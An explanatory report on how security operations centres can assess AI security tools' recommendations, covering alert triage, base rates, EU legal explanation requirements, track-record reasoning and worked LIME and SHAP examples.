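# Explainability of AI security recommendations and what reverse-engineering model outputs can show

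## What AI security tools recommend and what it means to assess a recommendation

In computer security, explainability is the degree to which a person can find out why an automated tool made a particular recommendation, such as flagging a login as an attack or ranking one software flaw above another for repair. The people who need to know usually work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and decides what to do about alerts, which are security tools' notices of possible attacks.

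SOCs have adopted AI quickly and rather loosely. Crowley (2026) surveyed 444 practitioners for *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* and found that 79% used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. The other 43% used them without one, mostly with no systematic way of validating the results.

### From detection to closure

SOCs range from a small business where security is somebody's extra duty to a national centre serving a country, according to *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from the American non-profit MITRE. Their division of labour is more uniform. Tier 1 analysts, often junior, triage alerts, which means making the first decision on whether to dismiss an alert or escalate it to tier 2 for fuller investigation. Tier 3 does forensics and hunts for intruders that no alert has caught, according to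 Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*. Some accounts, such as *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), add a fourth tier for the manager.

Machines across the organisation record logins, file changes and network connections, and a central store called a SIEM (security information and event management system) collects the records and makes them searchable. A detector, either a hand-written rule or a machine-learning model, scans the records and raises an alert when something matches. Software then groups alerts that share a file, a user or a network address into an incident before anyone looks at them.

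The person then mostly gathers information. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports fourteen months of fieldwork in a university SOC, where two of the researchers worked shifts as tier 1 analysts. For a typical alert, they looked up an outside address in threat-intelligence services, searched the SIEM for the internal machine that had contacted it, matched that machine's temporary network address to a device, and matched the device to a person. They spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs. Deciding whether the alert was an intrusion took a small fraction of the time. The analyst then wrote a report and closed the ticket, and was accountable for the decision regardless of what software had helped.

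Nearly all of these tickets are harmless. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one large SOC, where about one alert in ten thousand had any link to a real attack. Often the detection rule correctly matched a suspicious pattern, but the activity was legitimate in that organisation, which only local knowledge can establish. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) call such an alert a "benign trigger" in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*.

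### Kinds of recommendation

Here, a recommendation means any output that a security team should act on. The simplest kind is a verdict, such as a malware scanner's classification of a file as malicious or benign. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes Microsoft's Copilot Guided Response, which grades whole incidents as true positive (a real attack), false positive (a mistaken alarm) or benign positive (roughly, real but harmless activity). It uses a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of a few hundred decision trees. Microsoft retrains it every week on the grades that its customers' analysts gave to past incidents. The verdict is therefore a prediction of how analysts would grade the incident, and it inherits their habitual errors.

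Other verdicts come from hand-written rules ("raise an alert after ten failed logins in a minute") or from anomaly detectors, which learn what normal activity looks like and score departures from it. A high score means the activity is unusual, not necessarily malicious. Different methods can also prioritize different alerts. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (2026) compared two anomaly detectors and a policy that had learned from rewards which alerts to escalate, using 74,909 analyst-labelled alerts. The methods ranked largely different groups of alerts highest.

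Advice on which flaws to patch usually comes as a ranking. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a published flaw within 30 days. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, it uses gradient-boosted decision trees and about 1,400 signals. The older approach prioritizes flaws by severity, but fixing everything with a severity score of 7.0 or more can mean fixing over half of all published flaws, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*. Version 5 of EPSS, which the company announced for June 2026, scores more than 318,000 flaws. It achieved 0.633, compared with 0.514 for its predecessor, on a measure where random ordering gets about 0.025 and perfect ordering gets 1.0. A single flaw's score is hard to judge, though, because whether attackers exploit a flaw scored at 5% doesn't show whether 5% was the right estimate.

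Guided Response can also recommend actions, such as containing a user account, isolating a machine from the network or stopping a virtual machine. Freitas and Gharib explain that a person stays involved because a mistake might disable a critical system, so full automation would need something like 99% confidence. Their action model scored 0.99 out of 1 in offline tests, but that doesn't show it is reliable enough for full automation. Microsoft trained and tested it on alerts where analysts had already taken an action, and analysts take no action on most alerts. The score therefore measures how well the model picks which action to take, and is much weaker evidence that it can decide whether to act at all.

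A language-model agent produces a longer output, a written investigation. It is a program in which a language model chooses a search, reads the result and repeats this until it can write up the case. The agent that Banstola and colleagues built runs the same lookups as the human analysts and drafts the closing report. Its tools can only read data, so a run that goes wrong wastes time but doesn't change anything.

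The last kind of recommendation, a proposed dismissal, gets less attention than it should. Some systems learn from analysts' past behaviour to close benign alerts automatically; *CORTEX* (2025) describes one called AACT. Someone who loses their connection because of a wrong isolation will soon complain, but a wrong dismissal can go unnoticed because a closed alert may get no further review.

Tsegai and colleagues tested five common designs of language-model agent on 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack, and even the best design missed 40.4% of the attack-related alerts. Their own design, which uses a separate agent to challenge each proposed decision, missed 3.1%. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to people, a small burden given that 18.0% were attack-related. Of the 225 attack-related alerts, 220 came from an intruder scanning a website for hidden directories and WordPress weaknesses,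 so the test provides little evidence about how the designs handle later stages of a break-in.

Microsoft's grades can also serve as dismissals. Freitas and Gharib say their model rarely grades a real attack as harmless, but their figure of 2.4% is a share of all incidents. In their table for one region, the model graded 220 of 1,149 real attacks (19%) as false or benign positives.

### A running example

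This report uses one invented example throughout. A company's SIEM records two failed remote logins to an employee's machine from an address that has never connected before, followed by a third attempt that succeeds. Soon afterwards, the machine sends a large amount of data out of the network. The security tool gives the incident a score of 0.90 and recommends isolating the machine.

These facts fit two explanations, and the tool's output is the same for both. An intruder may have guessed a password and be stealing files, or an employee in a hotel may have mistyped a password twice, logged in, and started a backup.

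The 0.90 is a probability only if someone has calibrated the tool, which means adjusting its scores until about 90% of incidents scoring 0.90 turn out to be attacks. Otherwise, it may be the share of decision trees that classified the incident as an attack, or a measure of how far the incident is from normal, on the vendor's own scale. Microsoft uses 0.9 differently in Guided Response, setting a cut-off so that about 90% of the grades it displays are correct. That figure applies to all the grades above the cut-off taken together, not to any one incident.

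### Three questions that people run together

An analyst looking at the 0.90 might want to know why the model gave this output, whether the output is right, or whether the tool is sound in general. Each question requires different evidence. Someone has to examine the model or its behaviour to learn why it gave 0.90. Finding out whether there is an intruder requires investigating what happened, for example by phoning the employee or finding out where the data went. Judging whether the tool is sound requires many past cases with known outcomes.

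The answer to one question does not settle the others. Suppose the model based its score on the unfamiliar address alone and gave the data transfer no weight. That is a poor reason, since employees travel, yet there may still be an intruder. If the model instead weighed all the events as an expert would, it could still be wrong, because the employee may be in a hotel running a backup. Even if a tool is right nine times in ten, its track record doesn't show whether this recommendation is one of its mistakes.

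The literature tends to blur the difference between knowing why a model produced an output and knowing whether the output is right. Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure*, write that explainability "is not optional", partly because analysts need clear reasoning to cope with false positives. But a false positive is a wrong output, and that claim needs a further argument that knowing the model's reasons helps analysts spot wrong outputs. Sometimes it does. If the reason for the 0.90 is the unfamiliar address, and the analyst knows that the company opened an office there last week, the analyst can discount the score. The explanation helps in this case because the analyst has local knowledge that the model lacked.

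The law firm CMS, summarising guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on intelligent security tools, lists as a question for buyers whether they need to understand how the tool reaches its decisions. It separately raises the concern that staff may not know when to intervene.

The reasons for a recommendation can come from the model itself or from a separate method. A model is readable by design if a person can follow its workings, as with a short list of rules or a table of points. If the rule is "two failures, then a success from a new address, then a transfer above a set size", the rule is the explanation. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. The best-known type is feature attribution, which scores each input by its share in the output. Because the method is separate from the model, its account of the model can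 be wrong, a risk that does not arise with a readable rule.

Guided Response also shows up to five similar past incidents from the same organisation, and Microsoft's security researchers judged 94% of the ones they sampled relevant. These incidents may well help an analyst decide whether the verdict is right, but they are not explanations of either sort. A separate matching procedure selects them, so they reveal little about why the forest gave that verdict.

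### What "assessable" means

A recommendation is assessable if its recipient can, in the time available, tell right from wrong more accurately than by accepting or rejecting everything. An analyst can catch many wrong recommendations and still fall short of this standard. If 90 of 100 recommendations are right, accepting everything yields 90 correct decisions. An analyst who rejects 5 of the 10 wrong ones but also 6 of the 90 right ones makes 84 + 5 = 89 correct decisions, one fewer than by accepting everything.

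In general, let *p* be the share of recommendations that are right, *a* the share of right ones that the analyst accepts, and *r* the share of wrong ones that the analyst rejects. The analyst beats both blanket policies when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*r* > max(*p*, 1 − *p*).

Over-reliance means accepting wrong recommendations, which lowers *r*, and under-reliance means rejecting right ones, which lowers *a*. As the tool gets more accurate, the analyst can reject a smaller share of its right recommendations without doing worse than the tool alone. If *p* is 0.9 and the analyst catches half the errors, they must accept more than 94% of the right recommendations to match the tool's accuracy.

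This count weights all mistakes equally, but a SOC would not. Suppose every recommendation is to isolate a machine, a needless isolation does 1 unit of harm, and leaving an intruder connected does 10. Accepting every recommendation then does 10 units of harm. The analyst above, with 5 needless isolations and 6 intruders left connected, does 65.

Under this definition, a recommendation can be assessable without an explanation. In the running example, a phone call to the employee may be enough to assess the recommendation, even if it reveals nothing about the model. The time limit is essential, because, as Banstola and colleagues observe, automation defeats its purpose if verifying an AI's output takes more effort than working the ticket by hand. The limit also means that the same recommendation may be assessable for a tier 3 analyst with a free afternoon but not for a student on tier 1 with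 a full queue.

### What the customer can see

How far anyone can pursue the model's reasons depends on access. Vendors differ, but four levels cover most cases.

| Access | What the customer sees in the running example | What the customer can try |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | "Malicious: isolate the machine" | Check the facts of the case; keep a tally of past verdicts |
| Score | The same, with 0.90 attached | Compare scores across incidents |
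| Input features | The values the model took in: two failures, a new address, the size of the transfer | Change one value and see how the score moves, if the vendor permits test queries |
| Model internals | The decision trees or numerical weights themselves | Trace the calculation |

The proviso about test queries matters because a customer who can see the inputs but cannot vary them can only compare incidents that happen to occur. *Too Much to Trust* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) divides post-hoc methods along similar lines, into those that work on any model by altering inputs and watching outputs, and those that need the model's weights or internal signals. Many SOCs can only hope to use the first kind. Crowley found that the most common approach to AI tools, at 38%, was to use a vendor's product without customising it, and these buyers presumably see what the vendor chooses to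 display.

Full access to the model would not answer every question either. Guided Response starts with 67 numerical measures and a handful of categories, such as the detector and the organisation. Encoding the categories expands these inputs to tens of thousands of columns. A compression step then reduces the columns to about 40 combinations, which are the only inputs the forest uses. In a model built this way, a tree cannot split on failed logins alone, so even an engineer who could inspect every tree would probably need a post-hoc method to work out what the failed logins contributed.

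Reverse-engineering here means inferring a model's reasons from its inputs and outputs. Security people normally use the word for taking software apart. Disassembly recovers machine instructions from a compiled program, and decompilation tries to reconstruct the source code. Raff and colleagues stress the difficulty of this work, in which one wrongly decoded byte can make the disassembler misread what follows, and a single program can take an experienced analyst anywhere from hours to weeks. Still, the analyst has the entire program and a strict test of success, which is to compile the reconstructed code and compare it with the original.

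Someone querying a vendor's model sees only its answers, and two models can agree on every case tried while computing those answers differently. Suppose the score in the running example drops from 0.90 to 0.40 when a familiar address replaces the unfamiliar one. The address affects the output for this incident, but the two scores alone are not enough to determine whether the model responds to the address's country, to its absence from a list of past connections, or to something else that changed along with it.

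## Why security teams need reasons as well as accuracy figures

A security tool can have an excellent accuracy figure while most of its alerts are false. This is one reason security teams need more than the accuracy figures vendors already publish, even though working out a model's reasons from outside takes effort.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose that 10 of 10,000 events are attacks, and that a tool catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events. On average, it raises about 109 alerts, 9.5 on attacks and 99.9 on harmless events, so about 9% of its alerts are real. The vendor can still truthfully advertise 99% accuracy, because the tool classifies about 9,900 of the 10,000 events correctly, but a tool that never raised an alert would be 99.9% accurate.

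In general, let *π* be the share of events that are attacks, *t* the share of attacks that the tool catches, and *f* the share of harmless events that it flags. The share of alerts that are real is

*πt* / (*πt* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

Catching every attack would raise the share of flagged events that are real attacks only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while cutting the false flag rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. In 2000, the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson used this reasoning to conclude that false alarms limit the usefulness of intrusion detectors more than missed attacks do.

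The team has to distinguish real intrusions from false alarms, because giving every alert the same response does substantial harm whichever response it chooses. If a needless isolation again does 1 unit of harm and leaving an intruder connected does 10, isolating a machine for every alert does about 100 units of harm, and dismissing every alert does 95. The accuracy figure doesn't help the team distinguish between alerts because it is the same for all of them.

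Knowing what evidence a tool relied on can prevent an analyst from counting it twice. Suppose the odds that an event is an attack are 1 to 999 before the tool runs. The tool flags attacks 95 times as often as harmless events, so an alert raises the odds to 95 to 999, or a probability of about 9%. The analyst then notices that the login came from an unfamiliar address, which is 20 times as common in attacks as in harmless events. Multiplying the odds by 20 gives 1,900 to 999, or about 66%, but this assumes the address is new evidence. If the tool raised the alert purely because of the address, the probability is still about 9%. The analyst can't know which figure is nearer the truth without knowing what went into the alert.

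### Local knowledge and false alarms

Other evidence comes from inside the organisation, and a vendor's model has no access to it. Without that evidence, the IT department's regular Sunday vulnerability scan can look like an intruder searching for weak points, and a developer who habitually logs in at 3 a.m. and copies whole databases like a thief.

For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21, from seven SOCs. The figure in the title is one lead analyst's estimate of the share of alarms that are false, not a measurement. The researchers concluded that most of these alarms were benign triggers, set off by legitimate activity.

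The interviews include examples of what an analyst has to know. One team investigated a surge of unusual network traffic that turned out to come from a security tool the company had just installed. The networking team, who sat next to them, didn't know the cause either. Another team investigated large data flows to an outside company before discovering that their customer had recently bought that company. A third team had a customer that sold a product called a "drop table", presumably a folding table. Every sale set off an alarm for SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query, because DROP TABLE is also the SQL command that deletes a table.

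Only two of the 20 survey respondents used machine-learning tools, so the study is best read as a record of earlier practice. The complaints it reports about unexplained alarms mostly concern conventional detectors whose vendors kept the rules secret. Still, an analyst is in much the same position with an opaque model as with a secret rule. One interviewee was given a one-sentence description of a filter but no access to its logic, and said it was hard to respect an alarm like that.

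Distrust of this kind can lead to costly breaches. Alahmadi and colleagues cite the 2013 theft of card data from the American retailer Target, where a newly bought detector flagged the malware. A SOC in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Target's staff had also turned off the detector's option to delete malicious files automatically.

*Indicator of Benignity* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies complaints about false alarms made to a major security vendor, whose lists of malicious internet domains feed the firewalls of more than 65,000 organisations. From 2019 to 2024, customers filed 123,491 reports that the vendor had wrongly listed a domain. The vendor's researchers accepted about 98% of them.

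That 98% is a share of complaints, so it doesn't show how often the detectors were wrong. The vendor received about 20,000 reports a year and detected about 1.6 million new malicious domains a day, or about one report for every 29,000 detections. That ratio isn't the error rate either, because customers report only the mistakes they notice and care about. Many of the accepted reports concerned detections that were correct when made, because small businesses' websites really had been hacked and the owners had cleaned them up before anyone complained.

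The customers often knew things the vendor didn't. In 8,034 reports, they said they owned the domain. Most of these cases came from a detector that looks for names imitating well-known ones, and a company's own spare domains can look like imitations of its main one. Public ownership records might once have confirmed who owned a domain, but privacy rules now hide many owners' names.

Local knowledge was not always enough. Some customers argued that a domain was harmless because it displayed an error page or redirected them to Google, but attackers use both tricks to hide malicious content from investigators. Liu and colleagues recommend telling customers more about why a detector flagged a domain, especially when someone has hacked a legitimate site. A customer who knew the site had served malware on Tuesday would have less reason to trust a blank page on Friday. The recommendation is plausible,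 but the study did not test whether such details improved customers' judgements.

### Deciding, repairing, tuning and defending

Security teams want reasons for several purposes, and a reason that serves one can be useless for another.

In the running example, an analyst has to decide within minutes whether to isolate the employee's machine. A useful reason points to something the analyst can check. If the score rests mainly on the unfamiliar address, the analyst can ask whether the employee is travelling. If it rests on the outgoing data, the analyst can look up where the data went. Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed an analyst who needed evidence about the event more than a theory of the detector. The analyst wanted to see the network content that had matched the rule and a few bytes after it, because without them it was impossible to confirm that anything bad had happened.

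If there was an intruder, isolating the machine doesn't fix the guessed password, which may also open the employee's email. The team has to find out how the intruder got in, which accounts they used and what they took. A model's reasons are at best a lead. The model might have correctly flagged the incident because of the size of the transfer, which doesn't show how the intruder got in. The team has to get the answers from logs and the machine itself.

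Security teams also need reasons when they tune the tool. Suppose the employee was in a hotel after all, and the same false alarm recurs for everyone who travels. The team could raise the score needed for an alert, exempt certain addresses, or exempt certain employees. To choose well, they need to know what is raising the score. If a wrong explanation leads them to exempt the wrong thing, the false alarms will continue and real attacks may go unnoticed.

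A correct diagnosis may not lead to an easy fix. The web-hosting service weebly.com accounted for 2,125 of the reports Liu and colleagues studied, far more than any other domain. Exempting the whole domain would have stopped the complaints, but attackers host malicious pages there too. The furniture seller's SOC had the same problem because it could not switch off its SQL injection alarm.

Security staff may have to explain to a manager, auditor or regulator, months afterwards, why they did or didn't isolate a machine. Raghvendra Singh, a doctoral student at the University at Buffalo, interviewed 32 security professionals about how they work with AI tools. According to the university's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations*, the interviewees considered both whether an AI's output was "convincing enough to act on" and whether they could justify acting on it later.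 When people disagreed with the AI, their organisations used second opinions, dual approvals and written records of each override.

The university's article, which AI wrote and staff edited, reports 32 interviews. *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification with AI Under Infobesity* (Singh and Mulgund, 2025), an earlier conference paper from the project, draws on 12. Both describe what professionals say they do, and neither measures whether their decisions were right.

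If analysts must write a justification for overriding the AI's advice but not for accepting it, accepting is less work and carries less personal risk. The rule could therefore increase over-reliance on the AI, even though it is meant to promote accountability. Requiring a short reason for both decisions, at least in a random sample of cases, would reduce the imbalance.

A tidy but false explanation can also make a wrong decision easy to defend, because it may satisfy an auditor who has no other evidence. It is safer for security teams to keep the facts the analyst had at the time, along with the tool's version and output. Even large vendors do not always do this. Liu and colleagues had to gather the evidence again because the vendor they studied did not permanently store its researchers' reasons for accepting or rejecting complaints.

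The four purposes also conflict, because analysts have limited time. An auditor may want every confidence score and source, but the analyst on shift has to read them. Singh and Mulgund call this burden "explanation load". The tool reduces the number of alerts, but somebody must interpret and verify the rationale for each one. Analysts do ask for reasons, as they did in the study by Rastogi and colleagues, but an organisation that supplies every reason with every alert may only move the bottleneck from the number of alerts to the time spent checking each one.

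### What European law requires

European law gives some people a right to explanations of AI decisions and requires some AI systems to be understandable to their users. These rules don't cover most security tools.

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system's instructions must include accuracy figures and, where applicable, information that helps users explain the output. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to interpret and override its output and to stop the system. They must also remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Neither article prescribes an explanation method.

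Neither applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed both. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems whose use is listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to safety components of products covered by Annex I, such as lifts. They were postponed partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, so there is no agreed standard yet for how transparent these systems must be.

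Annex III lists safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but Recital 55, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes". This exclusion can apply to AI tools in an electricity company's SOC. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's summary, *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), monitoring an electricity grid's networks for cyberattacks is not high-risk, but detecting anomalies in the grid's power distribution or stability is, provided that the operator is on its government's list of critical entities. Two anomaly detectors built with the same methods and used in the same control room could therefore be subject to different legal requirements.

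| Tool | Is it high-risk under the AI Act? | When Articles 13 and 14 start to apply |
|---|---|---|
| Alert triage in an ordinary company | No | Never, unless its use changes |
| Cybersecurity monitoring of an electricity grid's networks | No, under the draft guidelines | Never, unless its use changes |
| Anomaly detection for grid stability at a listed critical entity | Yes, under the draft guidelines | 2 December 2027 |
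| Scores of employees' behaviour that influence discipline or dismissal | Probably | 2 December 2027 |
| A security component built into a regulated product | Possibly | 2 August 2028 |

SOCs are most likely to overlook the employment row. Annex III covers systems intended to monitor and evaluate the behaviour of workers, and many security products score employees' behaviour to find stolen accounts or dishonest insiders. Recital 55 concerns safety components of infrastructure and doesn't give cybersecurity tools a general exemption.

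Whether a security tool counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act depends largely on its use. A tool that recommends isolating a machine because somebody may have stolen a password is protecting the account and is probably not evaluating the employee. The case for high-risk status is strong if the tool ranks employees as insider risks and managers use the ranking to discipline them. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that, under the draft guidelines, the test is whether the system materially influences employment decisions, even when a manager formally makes them. The Act exempts some lower-risk uses, but the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that systems that profile people, including monitoring tools that score behaviour, do not qualify for this exemption.

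The product row is less certain. The Commission has treated AI cybersecurity components in some wireless devices as high-risk, according to Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission*. Its draft guidelines also list cybersecurity systems as potentially covered by the Annex I rules, as Open Legal Blog Archive's *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026) reports. But the draft dates from May 2026, and the July regulation then narrowed the definition of a safety component to focus on the health and safety of people and property, so a component that protects only data is now less likely to qualify. This category concerns security functions inside products, and a SOC's own triage software would rarely fall into it.

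McCann FitzGerald explains that an Annex III system already in use before December 2027 stays outside the rules until somebody significantly changes its design, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. If a vendor retrains its model every week, it may be hard to say when the design has changed.

Article 86 gives rights to the person affected by a decision, so an analyst puzzled by an alert cannot use it. As worded in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, it covers decisions that rest on the output of a high-risk Annex III system and have legal or similarly significant effects. An employee dismissed over an insider-risk score could ask the employer for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right does not cover safety components of critical infrastructure.

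The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86. According to the dates in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, it has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The right it grants therefore probably has little practical effect until then. It may add little even afterwards, according to a commentary from the research consortium AlgoSoc, because the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, already contains an equivalent right that is not limited to high-risk systems.

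The GDPR already gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15 entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted that phrase on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, after a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough.

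The words "actually applied" seem to require faithfulness, meaning that an explanation reflects what really produced the output and isn't just a plausible story about the score. The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Computer scientists use the term "counterfactual" for a changed input that would have received a different output.

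Few SOC recommendations reach the threshold. Disconnecting an employee's laptop for an hour is probably not significant enough, and the decision is not solely automated if an analyst makes it. A bank's security system that permanently closed a customer's account without human review would be much more likely to qualify. The rule might still apply if the bank added a human who approved every closure. In a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it.

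Explaining a security decision carries a risk, because a counterfactual that helps an honest customer correct a mistake can also help a thief avoid detection next time. The court left disputes over trade secrets to regulators and judges, who must weigh them case by case, and the GDPR allows national laws to restrict access rights for purposes such as preventing crime. The Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so organisations should check the current text before relying on this account.

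### Official guidance

Government guidance on AI in security operations is mostly voluntary and contains little about individual explanations. In December 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to three problems: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. SOC tools belong mainly under the second. The profile lists outcomes for organisations to work towards and does not certify any method of explanation.

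NIST's older *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is more specific about what makes an explanation good. Under its principles, a system should give a reason for its output, users should be able to understand the reason, the reason should correctly reflect how the system produced the output, and the system should operate only within the conditions it was designed for. The second and third principles are easy to confuse. An analyst can understand an explanation that cites an unfamiliar address even if the model never used the address.

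National cyber agencies have focused on oversight. In December 2025, the American and Australian agencies, with partners including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, published principles for using AI in industrial control systems, such as those that run water plants. The agencies advise operators to keep testing their models, maintain human oversight and transparency, and include AI in their incident response plans. An operator could follow all of this sensible advice and still be unable to say why a model flagged a particular valve.

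### The case for relying on a track record

Some people doubt that reasons are necessary. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine often has to rely on treatments that work for unknown reasons, and that careful testing of accuracy can matter more than explanation. Security teams already rely on tools they don't fully understand, since few analysts could say how their antivirus scanner recognises a particular file.

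The argument for relying on accuracy figures alone is strong when a tool is almost always right. If 99% of its recommendations are correct, explanations that help an analyst catch half of the errors but also lead them to reject 1% of the good recommendations would make the team's decisions worse overall, and would take time to read.

But unlike medicines, malware detectors face attackers who buy the same security products as their victims and experiment until they get past them. A detector's good record last year may therefore be a poor guide to its performance next month. Knowing the reasons for its scores could give some warning, for instance by revealing that a score depends on something an attacker can easily change.

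A track record can justify using a tool without reasons only if it covers the same kind of recommendation, in a similar organisation, with a similar share of real attacks. Averages across different kinds of detector can hide large differences. In the data from Liu and colleagues, general-purpose detectors raised about 5,000 detections a day and drew 8,518 complaints in total. Detectors for hacked or malicious websites raised about 260,000 a day and drew 87,596 complaints. Detectors for names generated by malware raised far more detections than either but drew only 1,130 complaints.

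Someone must also establish the outcomes independently. If analysts see the tool's verdict before recording their own, their agreement partly measures the tool's influence over them. Analysts also have to wait long enough for mistakes to surface. Half of the complaints that Liu and colleagues studied arrived more than 120 days after detection, and only about 10% came within a week, so a one-month trial would have missed most of them. Because websites change, the record should state whether each verdict was right at the time, rather than whether it looked right when someone complained.

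Missed attacks are harder to count. In the example of 10,000 events, the tool misses roughly one attack for every 20,000 events it doesn't flag, so a random check of a few hundred would almost certainly find none. Teams can stage attacks to see what the tool misses, but this tests only the methods they thought to try.

The record must also contain enough cases. If a tool makes no mistakes in *n* independent cases, the team can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that fewer than 1% of isolations are wrong therefore takes about 300 isolations without a mistake. A SOC that isolates two machines a week would need nearly three years. If the vendor retrained its model every week, as Microsoft does with Guided Response, that record would cover about 150 versions of the model. The vendor could reach 300 much sooner by combining its customers' results, but most of those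 cases would come from organisations with different staff, software and habits.

These conditions are easiest to meet for frequent decisions whose mistakes do little harm and are reversible, such as blocking one obscure domain among thousands. A team could reasonably act on those verdicts, give customers an easy way to complain, and look for reasons only when something goes wrong. The conditions are much harder to meet for shutting down a hospital server, which a SOC might do once in a decade. Even for frequent decisions, a track record can only show that the error rate has risen. To lower it again, an engineer will need to know what the model is responding to.

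## Estimating which inputs drove a verdict

An engineer who needs to know what a model is responding to often starts with feature attribution. In the running example, the tool might display a bar chart of each input's share beside the 0.90, with a long bar for the failed logins and a slightly shorter one for the unfamiliar address. The second bar does not always show how much the score would fall if the address were familiar, and the engineer can't tell from the chart when it does.

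The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, need only the ability to change the inputs and query the model. As a simplified example, suppose the tool uses only two inputs, the unfamiliar address (A) and the failed logins (B). Its model, Model 1, scores an incident 0.10 with neither, 0.30 with A alone, 0.40 with B alone and 0.90 with both.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME relies on the idea that even a complicated model may behave almost linearly among cases very similar to the one being explained, much as a short piece of a curve looks straight.

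LIME makes variations of the incident by switching off random selections of its inputs, and gets the model's score for each variation. It then fits a linear model to those scores, giving more weight to the variations that are most like the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME finds the linear model *g* that minimises

Σ *w*(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]²,

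where the sum runs over the variations *z*, *f*(*z*) is the original model's score and *g*(*z*) is the linear model's. The weight *w*(*z*) is exp(−*D*²/*σ*²), where *D* is the distance between the variation and the original incident, and *σ* sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. LIME also limits the number of inputs with non-zero coefficients, so that a person can read the result.

Model 1 has only four possible variations, counting the original. Suppose the original gets a weight of 1, the two variations with one input switched off get 1/2 each, and the variation with neither input gets 1/4. The best linear fit then assigns 0.40 to A and 0.50 to B. This fit predicts a score of 0.47 for B alone, but Model 1 gives 0.40.

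If all four variations get the same weight, A's share becomes 0.35 and B's becomes 0.45. Model 1 is the same, but the definition of "nearby" has changed. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is strongly nonlinear near the case, and they suggest measuring how well the linear model fits and showing users the result. That measurement would help here, because a poor fit suggests that the inputs' effects do not simply add up.

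### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which is based on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and the score as the payout. It adds the inputs one at a time, records how much the score changes with each addition, and averages each input's changes over every possible order.

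In Model 1, A and B can join in two orders. If A joins first, it raises the score from 0.10 to 0.30, and B then raises it to 0.90, so A contributes 0.20 and B 0.60. If B joins first, B contributes 0.30 and A 0.50. On average, A contributes 0.35 and B 0.45. These add up to 0.80, the total increase from 0.10 to 0.90.

In general, let *M* be the number of inputs, and let *v*(*S*) be the model's average score when only the inputs in the set *S* are present. The share of input *i* is

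*φ*(*i*) = Σ [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set. The factorials count the orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*.

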